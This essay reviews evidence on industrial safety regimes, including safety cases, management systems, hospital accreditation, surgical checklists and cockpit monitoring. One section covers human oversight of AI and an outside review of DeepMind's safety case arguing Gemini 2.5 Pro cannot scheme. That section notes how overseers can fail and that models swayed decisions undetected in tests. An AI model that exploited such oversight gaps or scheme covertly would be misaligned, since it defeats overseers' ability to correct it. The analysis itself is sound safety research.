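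A company may not want to do this well. Suppose its managers see a 10% chance that an analysis of the plant will reveal a change worth $1 million to the company, and otherwise expect to gain nothing. The analysis is worth $100,000 on average, so they will pay for it if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that it will reveal a hazard that the regulator would force the company to fix for $2 million. The expected value drops to minus $100,000, so the company is better off skipping the analysis. A rule that only makes companies carry out the plans they choose to write can therefore discourage them from planning at all.

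What the regulator has to enforce depends on the company's interests:

| | The company gains by carrying out the plan | The company loses by carrying out the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Planning looks worthwhile beforehand | Nothing | Carrying out the plan |
| Planning does not look worthwhile beforehand | Planning | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think that regulators usually have to enforce both planning and implementation. Massachusetts enforced only planning, with a law that required companies to look for ways to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to act on what they found. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified.

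Enforcement was weak in the early years of the American food rules. The FDA inspected fish processors only once a year, and in about half of the inspections the production line it had chosen was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors still had plans that violated them. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but when it reviewed 47 plants in depth it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the company's hazard analysis was incomplete. Companies are allowed to plan because they can spot hazards that inspectors would miss, but they can also leave those hazards out of the plan with little fear that anyone will notice, which is a serious problem for the theory.

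Even so, the early results were encouraging, though Coglianese and Lazer point out that none of the comparisons controls for other causes. *Salmonella* became 10% to 60% less common in meat, depending on the product, and illness from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the main American rule on managing chemical hazards dates from 1992, about halfway through that period. Emissions of toxic chemicals fell sharply in Massachusetts, but many neighbouring states without such a law also did better than average. The *Salmonella* figures are probably the best of these comparisons, but the department had also begun testing meat against fixed *Salmonella* limits, which may have contributed as much to the fall as the planning did.

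### Safety management systems in airlines

Aviation regulators adopted a similar approach, called safety management systems. According to *Background*, Transport Canada's page on these systems, one reason was that the accident rate had been falling since the Second World War but had levelled off, so more flights would mean more accidents.

NTSB's *Implement Safety Management Systems in Aviation* lists four components: safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. Under the safety policy, an airline's senior managers commit to safety and assign responsibilities. Safety risk management means finding hazards and deciding how to reduce their risk. For example, pilots' reports and flight data might show that aircraft often approach one airport too fast. A team would estimate how likely this is to cause an accident and how bad the accident would be, then choose a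 remedy, such as a new approach procedure. Safety assurance means checking whether pilots follow the procedure and whether fast approaches have become rarer. If they haven't, the team tries something else. Safety promotion covers training staff and telling them what the airline has learned from their reports, so that they keep reporting.

A system like this involves a lot of measurement, so an airline that runs one well is judging its safeguards by results, at least by results short of an accident. The regulator instead checks that the airline has the system and uses it, without setting a limit on how often fast approaches may occur. In 2015 the FAA required airlines to have such systems, and in 2024 it extended its requirements.

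Safety management systems have less scientific origins than their name suggests. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012) traces them to a 1970s British committee led by Lord Robens, which argued that managers should take responsibility for the risks their companies create instead of just obeying detailed rules. Companies then wanted to know how to comply, and regulators put together whatever looked like good practice. Thomas suggests that one could define the modern system as "an arbitrary collection of activities". When Australia's aviation regulator listed the benefits of these systems, from fewer accidents to lower insurance premiums, it cited no scientific evidence for any of them.

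### The safety case after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline after the fire began. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended requiring every operator to present a safety case, and the government made this compulsory in 1992.

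A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In its safety case, the operator of a British platform describes the installation and how people will run it. The operator identifies the events that could cause a major accident, assesses the risks, and shows that it has made them as low as is reasonably practicable. It must also show that its management can keep the protections working. The operator may not run the platform until the Health and Safety Executive, the government's safety regulator, has reviewed and accepted the document.

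The argument breaks a broad claim into narrower ones that somebody can check. For example, the claim that the crew would survive a fire might depend on the claims that everyone can reach a refuge in time and that the refuge will keep out smoke until rescue comes. Timed drills could support the first and fire tests the second. A sceptical reader can then ask whether the crew held the drills in the dark, or whether the test fire was as hot as burning gas.

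*Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, a chapter of the National Academies' study of high-hazard industries, explains why offshore regulators like this approach. A disaster on a platform tends to come from several things going wrong together, and the combinations differ between platforms and change over time. Rules about single valves or procedures can't cover every combination, so the safety case supplements those rules. Injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of disaster, because a company can make everyday work safer with little discernible effect on the risk of an explosion.

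The approach suits some companies better than others. When the American pipeline regulator extended its management rules to local gas networks, many small utilities complained that they lacked the engineers to design a programme and would rather be told what to do.

No accident on the scale of Piper Alpha happened in British waters in the thirty years after it. None had happened there before 1988 either, so this is only slight evidence that safety cases work.

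### Do safety management systems reduce accidents?

Thomas's review found 2,009 articles on safety management systems and kept the 37 that reported figures on safety. Only 14 of these concerned systems meant to prevent rare disasters, three concerned aviation, and none concerned railways. Eighteen relied entirely on survey answers. In many studies the same people rated both the system and the safety of their workplace, so the two ratings could be correlated even if the system did nothing. The only randomised trial did not measure whether safety improved.

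The evidence is better for ordinary injuries at work. Fifteen studies had objective figures, and most found some benefit. Two found significantly lower accident rates at companies with certified systems, though safer companies may be more likely to seek a certificate. Findings differed on which parts of a system matter. In one study of construction, the parts that mattered were incident investigation, audits, the management of subcontractors and safety incentives. In another, of American manufacturing, they were identifying hazards, tracking efforts to control them and promoting workers' health.

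Thomas found only four studies with objective figures on rare disasters. In one, scores on a standard audit of companies' safety management predicted neither injuries nor leaks of dangerous substances. Another found no real relationship between everyday safety and major accidents. But a study of British offshore companies found fewer accidents where managers were more committed to safety. Thomas concludes that safety management systems appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, which seems fair for injuries at work but too confident for disasters.

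Defenders can reasonably say, as Thomas does, that disasters are too rare for such studies to detect an effect and that many of the systems were new. Another common defence is harder to accept. Thomas quotes a 2006 review that found accidents had fallen less than people expected after companies adopted these systems. Most practitioners still believed that an "effective" system prevents accidents, and concluded that companies had not adopted effective ones. They may have been right, but if a system counts as effective only when accidents fall, no accident figures could disprove their belief. Testing it would require somebody to describe an effective system in advance, then see whether the companies that have one have fewer accidents.

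The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which published Thomas's review, is studying safety management systems again because several recent investigations found significant problems with how airlines set them up and used them. *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*, under way in 2026, is meant to identify common deficiencies in airlines' systems.

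### Accredited and unaccredited hospitals

Hospital accreditation offers far more data because hospital deaths are common. Most American hospitals pay an independent body, usually the Joint Commission, to inspect them against its standards. State officials inspect the rest. Lam and colleagues at Harvard used 2014 records of about 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over to compare 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 inspected only by the state.

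| | Accredited | State review only |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |

The death rates come from Healthcare Dive. The readmission rates come from Crist, who also reports that patients rated their experience slightly higher at the state-reviewed hospitals. Readmissions after surgery did not differ, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in U.S. hospitals* (2018). Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, said that accreditation "doesn't seem to do much in terms of improving outcomes".

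The surgeon Carlos Pellegrini replied in a column for the American College of Surgeons, *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019). He notes that 93% of the state-reviewed hospitals had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital, while the Joint Commission's group included 216 of them. Large teaching hospitals treat the sickest patients, and the billing records did not show how ill each patient was. Small hospitals also rarely perform four of the six operations in the study, so the result for surgery depended almost entirely on hip replacements.

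Pellegrini then argued that the differences Jha's team called modest were important. Among more than 3 million medical patients, 0.4 percentage points comes to 12,000 fewer deaths. This argument conflicts with the first complaint, because if the hospitals are too different to compare, the 12,000 figure is unreliable too. Pellegrini could answer that sicker patients would make accredited hospitals look worse than they are, so the true benefit must be larger. But big hospitals also have more specialists and better equipment, which would save lives with or without an accreditor, and the study can't separate these effects. The study also compared two kinds of inspection, so it could not have shown that inspecting hospitals is useless.

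Other studies have found mixed results. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021) reviewed 24 studies of patients' outcomes, of which 15 found a benefit, 5 found no benefit, and none found overall harm. Several of them compared hospitals that complied closely with the standards to hospitals that did not, and hospitals that comply well may also be better in other ways. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) used a stronger design, following hospitals over time alongside a comparison group. It found no significant improvement overall, and deaths in hospital may even have risen. The researchers wondered whether accredited hospitals had begun to receive sicker patients, but that explanation is less convincing because deaths from heart attacks rose too. A small benefit from accreditation is still plausible, but the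 evidence for it is weaker than one might expect for a safeguard that most American hospitals pay for.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

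The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod Review (2009), found that this safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft. BAE had presented the work as complete when it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The ministry's team did not supervise the work properly, and QinetiQ, which was supposed to check it independently, approved it without checking it adequately. Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was that nearly everyone assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had been flying for over thirty years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork.

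Both sides of the argument can cite the Nimrod. An official who checked only that it had a safety case with an independent signature would have approved it. But the assessors went wrong partly because they trusted a record of results, thirty years of flying, which had persuaded them that there was nothing to find.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the organisation write them itself instead of leaving them to contractors. The review also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers rather than reasons to feel safe. Defenders usually reply that a properly written safety case would have caught the fault. That reply is more convincing here than it is for management systems in general, because the danger was a fuel system next to a hot duct, which a competent engineer looking for fire hazards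 could have found. However, it is difficult for outsiders to know whether anyone has looked for such hazards.

### Four conditions for human oversight of AI

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reason about human oversight of AI in much the same way. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, ask what a person would need to do that, and conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

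| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the system or its effects | The stop button does not work |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and how to reduce it | A warning leaves only seconds to understand it |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | The job is so dull that attention wanders |
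| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce risk, with due regard for other interests | The overseer of a hiring system is also the manager who has to find the best candidates |

Sterz and colleagues adopt an account of responsibility on which anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. Their definition therefore excludes overseers who take the blame for systems they had no power to correct.

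An organisation can check most of this before it switches the system on, and a failed check shows what to repair. It can test the stop button and look for rules that work against their purpose. For instance, requiring overseers to write a report whenever they override the system might make them more careful, but it might also make them stop overriding it.

The weakness is that the overseer needs "sufficient" causal power and "sufficient" knowledge, terms that Sterz and colleagues leave vague on purpose because different jobs demand different amounts. They also leave open how much effectiveness is enough. Even if a reviewer has good training, plenty of time and a working override button, the organisation can't tell whether the reviewer knows enough to catch the system's errors until it counts how many the reviewer catches.

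The two ways of judging oversight are compatible. The psychologist Markus Langer, who co-wrote the paper, also signed the definition by Gaube and colleagues, which judges oversight by how much it reduces harm. The four conditions can be read as a theory of what produces that reduction, and the theory may be wrong or incomplete.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

AI companies have begun to write safety cases of their own. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to do severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

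*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of DeepMind's argument. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months. One of their main objections concerned human oversight. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar supervision would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The whole argument depends on this premise, and the reviewers found little evidence for it beyond the analogy with employees.

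The reviewers offered counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither failure required stealth, because ordinary checks did not stop the change. The reviewers' definition of severe starts at $1 billion, which the CrowdStrike failure easily exceeds but the Knight Capital loss does not reach.

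Most of their other criticisms fit the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues. DeepMind did not specify who would review the model's work, who could approve or refuse an action, or how anyone would shut the model down, so a reader can't judge the overseers' causal power. The model might produce more output than people can read, or write code they can't follow, which would limit their knowledge. Tired reviewers who see too many alerts stop paying attention. DeepMind's own tests suggested that models could sway people's decisions undetected between 35% and 56% of the time.

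The reviewers set out to show that the model was not safe to use, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it. Their objections show that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm. They also had little contact with DeepMind, and could not tell whether the company had relied on the safety case when deciding to use the model or had written it only as research. Even so, the review supports one of the better arguments for safety cases. Outsiders did not scrutinize the Nimrod's safety case until after 14 people had died, but because DeepMind published its reasoning, outsiders could find a weak premise without waiting for an accident.

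Barrett and colleagues also argue that testing a model is never enough by itself. They want evidence that the company controls changes to the model, protects its tests from tampering, employs competent safety staff and can resist commercial pressure to weaken oversight. They base this partly on aviation, nuclear power and other industries, which never rely on product tests alone. Common practice in those industries is not very strong evidence, given how little Thomas found on whether management systems prevent disasters. The argument for controlling changes doesn't depend on what other industries do, because AI companies keep updating their models between major releases and could end up using a version they haven't tested.

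## Do procedures that work in studies work when they are required? Surgical checklists

Most studies of management systems and accreditation compare organisations that differ in many other ways, so they rarely show whether the safeguard had any effect. Researchers have better evidence on the World Health Organization's (WHO) surgical safety checklist. They have studied it in a small pilot, after a government pushed every hospital in a province to use it, and in programmes that helped surgical teams learn it. The results range from deaths falling by nearly half to no clear change.

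### Three pauses in an operation

The checklist dates from 2008 and has 19 items. A surgical team goes through it aloud at three points, much as pilots go through a checklist before take-off.

Before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm that the patient has consented and has verified their identity, the operation and the part of the body. They check that the blood oxygen monitor is working, and consider allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding.

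Just before the first cut, the whole team stops and confirms that everyone has given their name and role. The surgeon describes any critical steps, how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose. The anaesthetist and nurses raise their own concerns, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotic within the past hour.

Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms aloud that the count of sponges, needles and instruments is complete and that any tissue sample has the right label. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

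De Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016), in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, describe two ways a surgical checklist could help. It could directly ensure that particular steps are done, such as giving an antibiotic in time to prevent an infection. It could also help indirectly by improving teamwork, so that people speak up sooner and make fewer mistakes of every kind. One conscientious person can make sure the antibiotic is given, but a useful conversation needs everybody to stop and listen, and a ticked box is poor evidence that they did. De Jager and colleagues also warn that ticking boxes routinely could give staff a false sense of security, in which case the checklist might do harm.

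### The pilot in eight hospitals

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at hospitals in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara, a town in Tanzania. They chose one to four operating rooms at each hospital and recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients. They then told the local investigators where care was falling short, introduced the checklist with lectures, written materials or direct guidance, and followed another 3,955 patients. They tracked each patient until discharge or for 30 days, whichever came first.

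Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, or from roughly 56 patients to 32. Major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

The researchers also recorded how often patients received six of the safety steps, including timely antibiotics and a sponge count. Three hospitals had statistically significant falls in complications, but their figures don't show a simple link between the steps and the results. The hospital numbers used here are the researchers' own.

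| | Patients given all six steps, before | After | Major complications, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight hospitals | 34.2% | 56.7% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Hospital 1 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| Hospital 5 | 0% | 0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| Hospital 7 | 46.7% | 92.1% | 12.4% | 8.0% |

Hospital 5 never completed all six steps for any patient, but it did start giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who got them correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, which fits the direct explanation. Hospital 1 was already carrying out nearly all the steps, so the steps can't explain its improvement. Possible explanations include better teamwork, chance, and extra care by staff who knew that complications were being counted.

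Researchers call this last possibility the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues found that the improvement did not depend on whether an observer was in the room, which is some evidence against this explanation. But staff could have known about the project even when nobody was watching, so they may have made more effort throughout.

A general improvement in surgery is a less likely explanation, because the whole study took less than a year. Such improvement matters more over longer periods. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) summarises a later study of about 20,000 patients at the Auckland hospital. After the hospital introduced the checklist, patients spent on average one more day alive and out of hospital during the 90 days after surgery, but their death rate did not change significantly. Outcomes had been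 improving since 2004, several years before the checklist.

### Ontario's rollout

In July 2010 Ontario's health ministry began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. By September every hospital in the main study of the rollout had adopted one, 37 of them in April 2010.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted a checklist. For each hospital, they compared a three-month period ending three months before adoption with one starting three months after. The earlier periods covered 109,341 operations and the later ones 106,370. The rate of death within 30 days of surgery or before discharge went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the rate of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.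 The hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the first quarter of reporting and in at least 98% from then on.

In Ontario, the death rate among patients admitted to hospital fell only from 1.71% before the checklist to 1.58% after it. Although about 61% of all the Ontario patients had day surgery and a fifth had eye operations, the admitted patients' initial death rate was slightly higher than the pilot's, so the small drop doesn't seem to be because they were too healthy to benefit.

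The study was large enough to rule out an effect close to the pilot's, but the checklist may still have had a modest benefit. The best estimate was a 9% reduction in the odds of death, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. A fall of 0.06 percentage points across 106,370 operations would mean about 64 fewer deaths in three months, a worthwhile benefit if it is real.

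The results for individual hospitals show how smaller studies can mislead. After adopting the checklist, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of the 101 hospitals would show a significant change by chance alone. If only the six hospitals with fewer complications had published their results, readers would have had six more studies in favour of checklists.

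Some of the people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the paper's method and conclusions in a critique published by Longwoods. They feared that patients might suffer because of the paper.

### Scotland and South Carolina

Two later studies found larger benefits. Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, in *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths among surgical patients. A comparison group of patients who had not had surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is unlikely to explain the fall. The figures were national, so the result did not depend on a few enthusiastic hospitals. However, better surgical techniques or anaesthesia would also have helped only the surgical patients. The checklist was also part of a wider patient safety initiative, and the comparison can't separate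 its effect from that of the rest of the initiative.

South Carolina's programme was voluntary. According to Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*, the organisers invited every hospital in the state to work through twelve steps for introducing the checklist. Fourteen hospitals had finished by December 2013. Becker's ASC's *WHO Surgical Safety Checklist reduces postsurgical deaths* puts their share of the state's inpatient operations at about 40%. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) gives the death rates within 30 days of surgery, adjusted for patients' risk:

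| | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 hospitals that completed the programme | 3.38% | 2.84% |
| 44 other hospitals | 3.50% | 3.71% |

The 22% reduction in deaths that the organisers announced compares the change at hospitals that completed the programme with the change at those that did not. Deaths fell by 16% at the hospitals that completed it. The rest of the 22% comes from a rise in deaths at the other hospitals, which was not statistically significant. If that rise was due to chance, the benefit was probably nearer 16%.

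Death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme, so the hospitals that finished it were probably not already improving faster. But as with accreditation, good management could explain the difference, since a hospital with capable new managers might finish all twelve steps and also find other ways to save patients.

Alex Haynes, who led the pilot, worked on both of these studies. An equally favourable result from a separate team would be more convincing, though his involvement is no reason to dismiss the studies.

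### Randomised trials and reviews

When the Ontario study appeared, no randomised trial had shown that the checklist worked. De Jager and colleagues' review includes two trials published the following year. One of them, from Norway, used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually receives the checklist, but in random order. Comparing groups that have it with groups still waiting removes most of the effect of general trends. Across 5,295 operations, the complication rate fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The death rate fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that difference could have been due to chance.

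The other trial followed 700 patients having digestive surgery in India. The death rate was 10% without the checklist and 5.7% with it, a significant difference, but the share of patients with any complication hardly changed. The staff in both trials must have known when they were using the checklist, so extra effort could have affected the results of either trial.

The reviews reached different results, in large part because they counted differently. De Jager and colleagues examined 25 studies, 18 of which measured deaths. Deaths fell significantly in only 4 of those 18, none of them from developed countries. Qaiser and colleagues report a decrease in deaths in 12 of 13 studies, but they counted any decrease, including Ontario's small and non-significant one. Counting only significant decreases, as de Jager and colleagues did, can miss a real benefit when a study is small. Their conclusion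 about developed countries also predates the results from Scotland and South Carolina. Only four of their 25 studies had a comparison group over the same period, which is probably the best reason to give the Norwegian trial more weight than a count of studies.

Newer randomised research concerns a different checklist, which Norwegian patients fill in themselves. It has 26 items for before surgery, covering topics such as medicines and preparing for the operation, and 22 for afterwards. *Surgical patients' experiences with the Patients' Safety Checklist (PASC)*, published in October 2025, describes the trial of the checklist's effect on patients' outcomes as still in progress. A 2026 offshoot, *Effect of a patient-driven perioperative intervention on health literacy*, looks at how well patients find and use health information, which is at best a surrogate for their safety.

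### Overpromised or underdelivered?

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) asked in a follow-up article, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, whether the checklist had been "overpromised or underdelivered". The pilot study may have overstated what a checklist can do, or Ontario may have introduced a good checklist badly.

The pilot arguably overstated how much checklists would reduce deaths. At its four hospitals in richer countries, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant, so even the pilot gave little reason to expect deaths to halve in a place like Ontario. The argument is weaker for complications, because they fell even more in the Norwegian trial than in the pilot.

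The Ontario result stayed much the same when Urbach's team tried longer and shorter periods. They may still have looked too soon, because teamwork may take longer than six months to change, and the gap in South Carolina opened over three years. But the pilot counted from the first week of checklist use, so if its large effect was real, some of it should have been visible in Ontario within six months.

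Hospitals that choose to use a checklist may also benefit more from it than hospitals that are required to. Urbach and colleagues tested this by treating early adoption as a sign of enthusiasm, and found that early adopters did no better than late ones. This is only weak evidence against the idea, since a hospital might adopt early for other reasons. Scotland is a better counter-example because its improvement appeared in national figures.

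The remaining explanation is weak implementation. Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 said they had used a special intervention or educational programme, but the ministry did not require formal team training. Turley, Elam and Brindle (2023), in *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist*, contrast this with the sustained support in South Carolina. They interviewed 51 surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and administrators in five rich countries, many of whom had inherited a checklist they had no part in adapting. A Canadian administrator recalled the message from above as "You'll do it or else."

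The surgeon Atul Gawande, who co-wrote the pilot study, made a similar point about the South Carolina results, warning that checklists will not save lives if teams "treat them as just ticking a box" (Medical Xpress, 2017).

Training doesn't guarantee success either. In a British study that de Jager and colleagues reviewed, staff took a one-day teamwork course and then received coaching. The complication rate rose from 21.5% to 26.8%, while it fell slightly in a comparison group.

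Weak implementation is a convenient explanation for any disappointing result, as it was for safety management systems. With a checklist, though, an observer can test that explanation by watching what the team does.

### What reported compliance measures

A hospital in the Netherlands made the checklist compulsory, but researchers found that staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Urbach and colleagues report that the odds of death fell to about a quarter of their level before the checklist when teams completed the whole list, did not fall when teams completed part of it, and were 57% higher when teams skipped it.

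A team may skip the checklist because the patient is bleeding to death, which would put the patients most likely to die in the group without a checklist. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection probably explains much of the bad result for incomplete checklists. That result is therefore not good evidence that the checklist works when people use it properly.

Researchers who observe operations directly have repeatedly found less checklist use than hospitals report. Colorado hospitals said the checklist was standard practice, but Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, judged compliance to be suboptimal after trained observers recorded 854 operations at ten of the hospitals. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, measured the gap item by item by comparing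 video of 45 gynaecological operations in one Copenhagen operating room with the same patients' electronic records.

| Average share of items completed | On video | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Before the anaesthetic | 40% | 80% |
| Before the first cut | 47% | 95% |
| Before the patient leaves | 57% | 92% |
| Whole checklist | 47% | 89% |

The pause before the first cut took place in every operation, so a measure that recorded only whether it happened would have given the team a perfect score. The pause typically lasted about 42 seconds and was supposed to cover eight items. On average, about a quarter of the people present during the three pauses were busy with something else.

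The 47% probably understates how much checking was done, because the researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. If a nurse silently confirmed an allergy, it didn't count. That standard is reasonable for a checklist meant to make people talk, but strict if the aim is only to make sure each step is done. The study also covers a single operating room, whose staff had agreed to be filmed, so it is weak evidence of how large the gap is elsewhere.

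Reported and observed use can differ without deliberate dishonesty. In Copenhagen, one nurse had to tick every item on a computer, including items that were the anaesthetists' job. Turley and Brindle (2026), in *Mining the Gap*, point out that in ordinary audits the person who reports compliance belongs to the team under review and may feel pressure to report a good figure. Their paper comments on a Belgian study of 212 blood-vessel procedures, which also found a gap between reported and observed use. In that study, surgeons with more experience of a procedure were less likely to complete the checklist.

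All this makes Ontario's figure of 98% hard to believe as a measure of what teams did. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* took its headline from the doubts of Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert who wrote an editorial to accompany the Ontario study. The inflated figure makes the death rates harder to interpret. Suppose a checklist prevents 20% of deaths when done properly and none when merely ticked off. If teams did it properly in 98% of operations, deaths would fall by almost 20%. If they did it properly in half, deaths would fall by 10%, close to Ontario's best estimate of 9%. But a checklist that prevented only 9% of deaths would produce the same result if every team did it perfectly.

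In the first case the ministry should pay for training, and in the second it should accept a modest benefit or look for a better safeguard. The ministry could not tell from its compliance reports which case it was in, but it could have found out by placing independent observers at a random sample of operations.

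## How many errors do human monitors catch in cockpits and hospital wards?

To find out how many mistakes a checklist catches, an observer has to record the mistakes as well as whether the team completed the checklist. In *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) did this for NASA on ordinary airline flights.

### 899 deviations on 60 flights

An airliner has two pilots. One flies, while the other, the monitoring pilot, reads out checklists, watches the instruments and is supposed to speak up if the flying pilot makes a mistake. Captains and first officers usually take turns flying, so both spend much of their time monitoring.

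Ben Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the spare cockpit seat on 60 flights at three airlines. He noted every departure from the written procedures and whether anybody corrected it. The researchers called these departures deviations rather than errors because some were sensible. For example, a pilot might skip a routine callout to answer an air traffic controller.

| Type of deviation | Number | Corrected | Catch rate |
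|---|---|---|---|
| Primary procedures, such as setting switches or programming the autopilot | 314 | 111 | 35% |
| Using checklists | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 22 | 6% |
| Total | 899 | 161 | 18% |

Pilots deviated an average of 15 times per flight, out of a great many chances to do so. One airline's checklists alone contained 197 items to read out or answer. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots deviated in well under 1% of their opportunities, and were more worried by how few deviations anyone caught.

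A monitoring deviation usually means that the monitoring pilot failed to call out or verify something. The flying pilot would have to notice this while busy flying, which makes the 6% catch rate for monitoring deviations less surprising. Many of these deviations were also minor. In 137 cases, the monitoring pilot made late or left out the call that the aircraft had 1,000 feet to go before levelling off. A chime sounds at about the same point, after which the call is already late. But leaving out all 211 late or missing callouts raises the overall catch rate to only 22%.

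The 35% figure is the best guide to how often monitoring catches mistakes in operating the aircraft, but the rate varied widely with the kind of mistake. Crews corrected 14 of 18 wrong entries on the panel that controls the autopilot and only 32 of 62 wrongly set systems. Dismukes and Berman suggest that people catch the mistakes whose effects are easy to see. Of the deviations that somebody corrected, the pilot who made the mistake caught 17%, the other pilot caught 63%, and other people, such as controllers, caught 19%. One pilot therefore caught the other's mistake in only about 11% of all deviations.

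Monitoring captains caught 27.9% of the deviations made by flying first officers, while monitoring first officers caught 12.1% of those made by flying captains. Captains made about as many deviations as first officers, so they needed monitoring just as much.

Other studies have found higher catch rates. Dismukes and Berman cite a study of 314 flights in which crews caught 36% of errors, and a simulator study in which they caught 63%. Berman recorded trivial deviations that other observers probably ignored, and a simulator doesn't reproduce all the distractions of a real flight. A catch rate therefore means little unless we know which errors the researchers counted.

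### Did the missed deviations matter?

Dismukes and Berman examined the consequences of deviations on 31 of the flights. Of the 518 deviations, 460 had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. For example, a missed callout did no harm if the autopilot levelled the aircraft anyway. But 44 deviations left the aircraft in a state that the crew then had to correct, such as flying at the wrong speed.

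Airlines require a crew to abandon an approach if the aircraft's speed, descent or configuration is still outside set limits at a certain height, usually 500 or 1,000 feet. Nine flights reached that height outside the limits, but only one crew abandoned the approach. The other eight continued and got within limits before landing, though one did so only at 200 feet and touched down farther along the runway than intended. Five were within limits by 500 feet, so Dismukes and Berman wonder whether a 1,000-foot limit is realistic.

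A small mistake can get past several checks. In August 2005 a Helios Airways jet took off from Cyprus with its cabin pressurisation set to manual, probably by maintenance staff. The pilots missed the setting during their preparations and on two checklists. They then mistook the warning of low cabin pressure for a different alarm, and passed out from lack of oxygen. The aircraft flew on by autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed in Greece, killing all 121 people aboard. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a milder case from the 60 flights. A first officer forgot to put the pressurisation system into flight mode, and neither pilot noticed during two checklists that covered it.

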